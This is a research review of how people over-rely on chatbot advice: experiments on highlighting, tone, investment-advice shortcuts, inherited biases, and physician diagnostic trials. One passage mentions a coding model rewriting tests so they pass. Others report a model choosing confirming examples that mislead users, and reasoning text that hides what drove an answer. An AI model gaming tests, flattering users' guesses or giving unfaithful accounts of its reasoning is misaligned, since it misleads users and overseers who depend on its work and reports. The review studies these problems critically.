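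Spatharioti and colleagues tested colour as a signal of doubt in a second experiment, with 120 participants and an older model, GPT-3. For one group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the more probable measurements highlighted in green, and a third saw no highlighting. On the pair of cars the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Highlighting made little difference on the easier pairs.

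The highlighting worked because it prompted people to check in the right place. Some participants began by asking the model to compare the two cars directly. Of these, only two of the 19 without highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question. With highlighting, five of 24 did on an easy pair, where the model was right, and 15 of 31 did on the hard pair.

But the researchers had made the signal more accurate and easier to act on than most real warnings. They had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the last pair, so a red number usually meant an error, and asking again usually corrected it.

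### Warmth of tone

Tone is the clearest test of claim B because an answer's tone gives people no reason to believe it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Everyone could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

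The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It had nearly the same effect on agreement with right answers, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). We would expect this pattern from a feature that persuades people without informing them. However, when the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version were not significantly less accurate than people with the neutral one. Each question had four options, so some of the people persuaded by the warm tone might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

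The estimates are also less reliable than a simple comparison of the two groups would be. Yazan and colleagues adjusted them for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, but measured both after participants had seen the chatbot's answers. If the warm tone changed those opinions, the adjustment could distort the estimate of the tone's effect.

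The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people looked things up. That depended almost entirely on the person. 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on checking.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can try to slow down people who accept answers too readily. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they take a tool's advice, usually by having them give their own judgement before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in 2021 on decisions about nutrition and found that they could reduce overreliance. Their work has influenced many later attempts to do so.

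Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model. They asked 400 participants to answer two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT law-school test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. In the fourth group, the model argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which one it recommended.

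The table shows how often participants switched to the model's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

People followed bad advice less often in all three altered versions, by 12 to 19 points, but none of the versions significantly changed how many questions people got right.

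Less overreliance may not lead to better decisions, for two reasons. First, rejecting bad advice helps only if a person's own answer was right, and participants answered just 36% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own. Many who rejected a wrong answer from the model kept a different wrong answer. Second, rejecting good advice on these questions always leaves a person with a wrong answer, because each question has only one right answer.

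Suppose that people with the highlighted advice disagree with good advice 100 times and with bad advice 100 times. Compared with ordinary advice, they reject 18 more pieces of bad advice. If 40% of those people had the right answer to begin with, this saves about seven right answers. But they also reject 14 more pieces of good advice, which loses 14. Overreliance has fallen by about a third, and people have seven fewer right answers. (The fall in good advice followed was not statistically significant in the experiment, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.)

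This tradeoff gets worse as the model improves. If the model's advice were good in 95 of every 100 disagreements, people who changed their behaviour in the same way would lose about 13 right answers and save fewer than one.

The disclaimer looks better, because people who saw it followed less bad advice and slightly more good advice. Bo and colleagues found a significant improvement in the ratio between the two (p = 0.04), but this was the only significant improvement among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could be due to chance. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they describe, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. People may also stop noticing a warning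 that appears on every answer.

Highlighting probably worked better in the car experiment because a red number marked a specific fact that people could ask about again. On the LSAT questions, it marked words that the model had been relatively unlikely to choose, which aren't necessarily where the argument goes wrong. Participants also couldn't ask a follow-up question, so they could do little with the warning except trust the whole answer less.

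Leaving the answer implicit had a different drawback. When the model in the jar task gave the steps of its estimate but left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Using the advice took more effort, whether it was good or bad.

Bo and colleagues' participants all gave their own answer first, including those who then saw ordinary advice, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helps. It does show that people who have answered first still follow a good deal of bad advice. The hiring managers also decided first, and the reasoning they were shown still swayed them. Pay combined with feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's third study, where people rejected more bad advice without accepting less good advice.

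### Which cues are good guides

A cue is a good guide to accuracy if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave explanations and tone to right and wrong answers alike, so neither could be a good guide. Participants had no way of knowing this. A person who can explain an answer in detail probably does know more than someone who can't, so trusting a person's explained answer is often reasonable. This works badly for language models because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Kim and colleagues got the explanations for Theta's wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct.

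People's own impressions can also mislead them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, but their agreement fell almost as much for right answers as for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the reasoning trace helpful, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

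People can judge an answer better by reading its source than by noticing that it cites one. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help by making answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A model's expressions of doubt are useful when they match how likely it is to be wrong, but users seldom know whether they do.

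Contradictions are a good sign that an answer is wrong, and people can find them without checking other sources. They appeared in three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. If a model were right 80% of the time and contradicted itself in 25% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, a contradiction would lower the chance that an answer is right from 80% to about 24%. Finding no contradiction would raise it only to 84%, so consistency alone is little reason to trust an answer more.

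## Whether a model's own reasoning shortcuts reach its users' decisions

In most of the experiments on bad advice, researchers planted the model's errors. To find out whether models take shortcuts on their own (claim A), and whether those shortcuts carry over into people's decisions, researchers have to study the model's own advice. This is harder, because advice can rest on a shortcut even if it contains no statement that a user could look up and find false.

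AI researchers also use "shortcut" to mean gaming a test or reward. For example, a coding model told to make a program pass its tests might earn a good score by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program. In this section, a shortcut means attempting the task but giving nearly all the weight to one or two inputs, which a model may do even when nobody is scoring it.

### Investment advice that mostly follows one answer

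Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked for shortcuts in models' investment advice, because legal standards require advisers to consider a client's whole situation, including age, income, time horizon and need for ready cash. They invented 1,000 clients and varied these details almost independently to separate the effect of each. They then asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4) to divide each client's money among 20 products and explain why.

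Ross and Lo fitted surrogate models to work out which of the client's details mattered. A surrogate is a much simpler program that learns to predict the language model's recommendations from those details. They fitted one for each of seven types of investment, using either a random forest (a large set of decision trees that sort clients into groups by one detail at a time) or a form of linear regression, whichever predicted better on clients it hadn't seen.

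The surrogate gives each detail a percentage of the total weight. In a random forest, a detail gets more weight if sorting clients by it leaves groups with more similar recommendations. If the surrogate predicts well and one detail has most of the weight, the language model behaves much as if it followed a one-detail rule. For the amount GPT-4o put into stocks, the surrogate explained about 88% of the variation between clients, and the client's stated risk tolerance also had 88% of the weight.

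Ross and Lo summarise the weights by squaring them and adding them up. The result would be 0.1 if ten details counted equally and 1 if a single detail decided everything. It was 0.78 for GPT-4o's stocks. They call this concentration of weight "heuristic collapse".

The table shows the weight of stated risk tolerance in most investors' two largest decisions: how much to put into stocks and how much into bonds.

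| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance had 57–88% of the weight, but that range fits only GPT-4o and the smallest GPT-5.4 model. The two larger GPT-5.4 models gave it more weight than any other detail, though much less than GPT-4o did. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the problem may have shrunk further.

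Web search helped unevenly. The biggest improvement was in GPT-4o's allocation to cash and savings, where the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82.4% to 42.1%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, that weight rose in both stocks and bonds. Searching also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios vary less from client to client, perhaps because the instructions told the models to look up interest rates, market performance and the state of the economy, which are the same for everyone. The models searched only when they were required to.

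Giving one detail heavy weight can be reasonable. In GPT-4o's advice on tax-advantaged accounts, which include a college savings plan, 84% of the weight went to whether the client had an education goal, and a client without one has little use for the plan. Ross and Lo note that Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models, also found that advice followed stated risk tolerance and considered this broadly appropriate under portfolio theory. Ross and Lo reply that risk tolerance measures only a client's willingness to take risks, while the legal standards also require advisers to consider whether the client can afford losses. People also tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising.

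The study didn't test human advisers on the same clients, and they might rely on risk tolerance just as heavily. The weights are also averages over all 1,000 clients, so a detail with little weight overall could still determine the advice in a few unusual cases. But it's hard to defend advice in which income has almost no influence, and a client who sees only her own portfolio can't notice this.

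### What newer models have outgrown

Some of the best-known findings about biased models are out of date, including one on the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, many people think that Linda, a former student activist, is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 made this mistake about as often as people do. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made it in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

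Good results on a famous puzzle may not carry over to an unfamiliar one. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that gives other software choices and probabilities instead of writing text. Jev answered each of nine puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat and ball, correctly 500 times out of 500. It also solved a classic conjunction puzzle 500 times out of 500. On an adapted version with a different person and occupation, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 conjunction puzzles, 54% of its answers broke the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone.

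Jev showed little or no sign of several other biases. For example, Imperatrice and colleagues told it the sum of two dice before asking it to sentence a shoplifter. Its average sentence was 0.3 months longer after a nine than after a three, compared with a gap of 2.5 months among legal professionals in a well-known experiment. It never recommended putting more money into a failing project. But reversing the order of the options in one puzzle about reducing risks lowered the share of sensible answers from 99.6% to 65.6%.

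*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether more thinking reduces these mistakes, as it should if models make them by answering too quickly. The study gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 management decisions covering six biases. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an unrelated number. The bias score is how far a model's average answer moved between the versions, as a fraction of the answer scale, so 0.2 means a shift of two places on an 11-point scale. The score is positive when the answer moves in the direction people's answers usually do.

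Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than comparable models that didn't. Their bias was 0.03 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model. But the models used little of the reasoning they were allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average and GPT-5.1 used 118, so the results don't show what much longer reasoning would do.

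Of the six biases, only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. On most of the others, the models tended to move the opposite way, so they were still responding to something irrelevant but weren't copying a human heuristic. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions that tested it, but with so few decisions the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

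Other studies of anchoring have conflicting results. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, two studies found less anchoring in reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

A model's biases can also depend on what it has just read. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that language models showed loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than gains) even when the prompt described it as a bias. When the models read detailed scientific reports, the size of the bias in the report predicted the size of the bias in their later answers.

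Claim A is therefore true of some models on some tasks, but a bias found in one model may be absent or reversed in another. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) similarly concludes that biases reduced in one context often return in another.

### From the model's advice to the user's choice

A model's shortcut can change how its users think only if the model's advice is skewed, the user follows it, and the user later applies the same skew without the model. The studies above cover only the first condition, because Ross and Lo's clients were invented and Jev's answers went to researchers.

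The faulty-advice trials are good evidence for the second link, but people may respond differently to skewed advice than to a wrong answer to a puzzle. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which participants matched a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. This suggests that people may be more likely to follow mildly skewed advice than obviously wrong advice.

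The Behavioural Insights Team's trial tested the first two links together without planting an error. People who had to consult its chatbot were more swayed by the decoy subscription, but less swayed by a random number when they estimated daily births in the United States. A model can answer the births question from its training data, whereas the management decisions in Kraishan's study had no such answer. A model may therefore be less likely to pass on a bias when it has better information than the misleading detail.

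A skewed adviser can shift people's choices in an unexpected direction. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, sycophantic advice moved people away from their initial leaning.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for models' biases in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were highly correlated (0.77 on average), and Spiro concludes that asking several models is little better than asking one. But this correlation overstates how much the models share, because each error is calculated by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias.

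Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and checked whether the human forecasts moved towards the models' over the following months. They did, but no more than one would expect from people learning about the events (p = 0.36). He points out that his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and that these forecasters were much more accurate than the models. A more basic problem is that the later human forecasts date from around February 2023, before any of the three models existed. The null result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether people who consult a model adopt its biases.

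### People who repeat a system's errors on their own

The best evidence on the third link comes from systems that are not language models. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and for the rest the rule was reversed. Some participants also saw a "positive" or "negative" label that supposedly came from an AI but was written by the researchers. The labels were right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on all ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light.

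In the second experiment, 199 people did this task and then classified 25 more samples with no labels. On the type of sample the AI got wrong, people with the AI made errors 35% of the time, compared with 6% for people without it. On the 25 samples without labels, the rates for that type were 18% and 5%. People who had used the AI were also more likely to extend its mistake to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled.

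The third experiment reversed the order for half of the participants. People who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the critical samples, and then on 33% when they worked alone. People who started alone made errors on 7%, but this rose to 37% once the AI was switched on, despite their forty samples of successful practice. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing did not fully prevent the errors.

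Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start paying full attention again, or that they may have learned the AI's rule. The samples with equal numbers of cells fit the second explanation better, because someone who was merely inattentive would have less reason to lean the AI's way. This matters for claim C, because a person who has learned that slightly too many light cells still counts as positive has a false belief about the disease but may examine each sample as carefully as anyone else.

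Their follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), tested whether a warning would help. In its second experiment, people warned that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes got 13–14% of the critical samples wrong after the AI was removed, compared with 24–31% for people who weren't warned. The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that never had the AI. Once everyone was working alone, people who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more errors than this group. People who had been warned did not differ significantly from either group. The inherited error is therefore repeatable, but it's less certain that a warning prevents it.

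Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, similarly found that a model can exaggerate a bias in the human judgements it is trained on. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" 53% of the time, although the right answer was "sad" for exactly half of the groups. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent and gave it little else to learn. When the network was trained on otherwise accurate answers with the same slight bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

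A new set of people then judged 300 groups of faces, giving each answer before seeing the network's, so they weren't copying it. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such drift.

People can also learn good judgement this way. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points while they worked with an accurate algorithm. Glickman and Sharot say that it can be rational to learn from a system you believe is better than you, even if it turns out to be biased.

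None of these systems was a language model. Vicente and Matute used prewritten labels, while Glickman and Sharot used an image network, simple algorithms and, in a third task, pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their participants also made the same narrow judgement dozens or hundreds of times, which makes a consistent bias easy to pick up. Someone who asks a chatbot once how to invest her savings sees only one portfolio and is unlikely to learn the rule behind it, though an adviser who uses the chatbot for every client might. A chatbot also gives reasons, which could make a bias more likely to persist or easier to reject.

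The Behavioural Insights Team's trial seems to come closest to testing all three links with a chatbot. At the end, everyone worked on a new decoy problem without the chatbot, and the groups did not differ significantly. But people had seen only one such problem with the chatbot, and a test with a single new problem could easily miss a small effect. Nobody seems to have repeated Vicente and Matute's design with a language model's own biases.

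### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing which examples to show them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. People typically guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is broader, these tests all succeed and don't reveal that the guess is wrong. This is a standard example of confirmation bias, although looking for examples that fit is often a sensible strategy.

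Batista and Griffiths show that a chatbot can produce the same result in a person with no such bias. Take someone who gives a 60% chance to "even numbers going up by two" and a 40% chance to the true rule, "any even numbers". Say that one in five triples of even numbers happens to go up by two. She tells the chatbot her first guess, and it offers 8-10-12. By the ordinary rules of probability, her confidence in the guess should now be

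0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 88%

A second example of the same kind raises her confidence in her guess to 97%. Her arithmetic is right. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot picked its examples from everything that fits the true rule, when it picked them to fit her guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such a chatbot doesn't bring users as a group any closer to the truth. If 60% of people with her beliefs state the narrow rule and 40% state the broad one, and each gets an example that fits the rule they stated, their average confidence in the narrow rule stays at 60%. Most become surer of it, but a minority see an example that rules it out.

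In the experiment, 557 people each had three rounds with GPT-5.1 to find a rule, which was "all three numbers must be even". In each round, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers varied how the model chose its examples.

| How the model chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
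| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The normal model had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a model instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Flattery therefore doesn't explain the normal model's poor result. The choice of examples is a better explanation.

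The most striking comparison, 29.5% against 5.9%, was exploratory. The planned comparison, between the normal model and the one that contradicted people's guesses, only just reached significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). More people dropped out of the group given random examples before giving their final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the model confirmed). Even with random examples, most people ended up doubting their first guess without finding the right one.

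Every participant used an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people do worse with GPT-5.1 than alone, although Batista and Griffiths say that the normal model "suppressed" discovery. That comparison would need a group that chose its own examples, as Wason's participants did, and they also tended to look for confirmation. No one tried a new rule afterwards without the model. The experiment is good evidence for the first two links, since the model's ordinary behaviour affected what people believed. It doesn't show that people reasoned less carefully, and the mathematics shows how they could be misled while reasoning well.

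### Whether the written reasoning gives a shortcut away

Many models now show their reasoning before they answer, and almost any model will explain its advice if asked. A user could spot a shortcut from this text only if it includes what drove the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. To test for faithfulness, they can add a cue to a question, see whether the cue changes the model's answer, and then check whether the cue appears in the reasoning.

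Kraishan cites two studies of this kind. Turpin and colleagues found that models can write plausible justifications for answers that depended on a cue the text never mentions. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models mentioned the hints that had influenced them in only a minority of cases. So users learn something useful when the text reveals a shortcut, but the model may have taken one even if the text doesn't show it. The hiring experiment found that displayed reasoning also makes people more willing to follow a model, so showing them incomplete reasoning could leave them worse off than showing them no reasoning.

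Ross and Lo's results suggest that better explanations may not mean better use of the client's details. They had two other language models compare the explanations that each adviser model wrote with and without web search. For GPT-5.4 Mini, these judges found the explanations written with search more thorough in 85% of comparisons. The judges also rated the GPT-5.4 models' explanations as more explicit about details such as debts, ready cash and taxes when the models had used search. Yet searching increased the weight of risk tolerance in Mini's stock and bond allocations. A client who read the longer explanation would have had more reason to think the advice was tailored to her, even though it depended more on her answer about risk tolerance.

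Asking a model for a justification may not help. When Okumura asked models for practical recommendations or for reasons to support them, only one of 200 replies kept the appropriate caution about cause and effect. A follow-up request restored the models' caution, but this helps only users who know to ask about cause and effect.

Users can check more directly by changing one detail and asking again in a new conversation. An aggressive investor who has told a chatbot she has 30 years until retirement could ask the same question with retirement two years away. If the recommended portfolio hardly changes, the model is probably giving her time horizon too little weight. This is a small version of what Ross and Lo did with 1,000 clients, and it doesn't rely on the model's account of its own reasoning. But no experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary users would think to do this, or how often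 they notice a shortcut by reading what the model writes.

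## Whether the pattern holds among professionals and in everyday use

Most experiments have used puzzles, trivia or invented tasks, and most participants were students or online workers paid small sums. A physician reading a patient's case has much more knowledge to check an answer against, but may also be short of time. People who ask a chatbot about their own lives have more at stake.

### Physicians who received planted errors

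Training on AI does not seem to protect physicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered prompting language models and evaluating their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

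Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The main score covered the diagnoses a participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Faulty advice on three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
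| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases, so these averages probably understate the effect on the other three. If the groups did equally well where both had sound advice, then physicians with faulty advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the affected cases, compared with 90.5% for physicians with sound advice. The gap would be 29 points, or 37 using the adjusted difference.

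The equivalent gap in Shaw and Nave's first study, between accurate and faulty trials, was about 40 points. The physicians may have been a little harder to mislead than people solving puzzles, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Some physicians also never saw the bad advice, since about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

The trial didn't measure how physicians performed without advice, so it can't show that those given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. Part of the gap between the groups could come from sound advice helping the other group.

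With only 22 physicians in each group, a few unusually careful or careless people could change the size of the effect. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 people enrolled, six more than the results cover, and in a trial this small the result could depend on who is missing. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even the low end of the interval is a loss of 8.3 points. But the size of the loss could be quite different in a real clinic, where physicians can question the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and may be more rushed.

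A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used a similar design with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group was also shown an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

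The abstract presents the result as a way to "preserve clinical judgment", but the physicians may not have been thinking any harder about the case. The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from three other models, so a physician who trusted every green light and distrusted every red one would score better. The method may also work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, because the other models may well make the same errors, and the light would then be green. They have no particular reason to share errors that researchers planted.

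It may also matter whether physicians see a model's suggestion before or after forming their own judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of clinicians and laypeople. Physicians tended to use a model's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But physicians who saw the model's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. The researchers had expected experienced clinicians to be less prone to this.

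### Good advice that physicians did not use

If physicians generally let a model reason for them, they should benefit when the model is better than they are. An earlier American trial found little benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine a set of written cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of two points (95% interval −4 to 8).

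GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher on the cases than the physicians who worked without it (95% interval 2 to 30). Physicians who could consult the model gained about an eighth of what they might have gained by giving it the whole case and copying its answer. Even the upper end of the interval for their gain, eight points, is half of that possible gain.

A physician may miss out on a model's good advice by not asking for it, by asking in a way that draws a poorer answer than the researchers' carefully written prompt did, or by reading the right diagnosis and keeping her own. Only the last is a refusal to defer. But none of the three suggests that physicians routinely pass the problem to the machine, and a theory that people surrender their judgment whenever a chatbot is available would not predict any of them.

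The two groups of physicians may have behaved differently because they received help in different forms. Those in Pakistan could open a finished recommendation for each case, while Goh and colleagues' participants had to question the chatbot themselves. The 20-hour course may also have made the physicians in Pakistan more willing to use the model. If either explanation is right, how much professionals defer depends a good deal on how a hospital introduces the tool, and a single figure for all physicians would be misleading.

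### How often people question an answer

Researchers mostly have to study conversation records to learn what people do outside experiments. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from one collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and another of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute to research.

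A language model sorted the replies by whether they checked, challenged or accepted the chatbot's answer. In Biswas and Lin's example, a chatbot says an official notice gives Friday as the application deadline. A user who asks "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies that the notice says Monday is challenging, and one who moves on to the next step is accepting. Of the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

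Users "accepted" the other 71.3% of answers only in the sense that they carried on without visibly questioning them. They may still have thought about those answers. A chat log doesn't show whether a user already knew that an answer was right, ran the code to see whether it worked, or looked the answer up in another window, as many of Yazan and colleagues' participants did.

Some acceptance also doesn't show up in the logs, because people who get what they want often leave without replying, and Biswas and Lin had to leave out answers that received no reply. Suppose each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one more answer, three-quarters of these answers would have qualified, and users accepted them all. The share of answers that people questioned would then fall from 28.7% to about 24%. It would fall further if we added conversations in which the user never replied.

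Questioning an answer also doesn't mean checking it well, since asking the same model "Are you sure?" may only produce the same mistake again. Nobody knows how many of the answers were wrong. Questioning 28.7% of them might be more than enough if 5% were wrong and people questioned the right ones, but it would be far too little if 40% were wrong.

Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five qualifying replies, users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task, probably in part because a program that fails to run gives its user an obvious reason to object.

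Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. But this gap shrank to a few points at most in the main estimates that compared replies within the same conversation. So questioning one answer doesn't seem to make users much more likely to question the next. Some users, or users doing some kinds of tasks, question more answers from the start.

The wording of the answers made little difference to how users replied. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. Users questioned the answers that invoked authority slightly more often than the others, though they should have questioned them less if they took such language as a reason to stop asking. Predictions of the reply based on an answer's features, including expressions of doubt, were barely better than chance, scoring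 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This evidence about surface features is weaker than the evidence from the experiments, because real answers that cite experts differ from other answers in many other ways. The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed replies that the model had labelled as checking or challenging and found about nine in ten of the labels correct, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

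### Whether people take more care when more is at stake

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In 72% of them, the user led and the model assisted. In 18.2%, the model did the work with little or no human involvement. This was most common when people wanted a presentation (58.7%) and rare when they wanted personal medical guidance (4.9%).

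The researchers also sorted tasks into four levels by how much harm an error could do and how hard it would be to undo. As the stakes rose, the share of conversations in which people used the output unmodified fell from 21% to 13%, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 to 12.4 turns. We would expect both changes if people check more when mistakes are more serious.

The pattern is less reassuring at the highest level, where people substantially reworked the output in 52% of conversations, compared with 60% at the second-highest level. They also criticised it less, and the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. When reporting the result, Shao and colleagues say that users are scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it. In their conclusion, however, they warn that the same behaviour might weaken human oversight "precisely where it matters most".

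The figures fit both readings. A person who asks Claude to explain a contract clause may be checking it, or she may not know enough to do anything but accept the explanation. The tasks differ as well as the stakes. Legal and financial questions were especially likely to be high-stakes, and most people can't rewrite a legal document as easily as a business plan.

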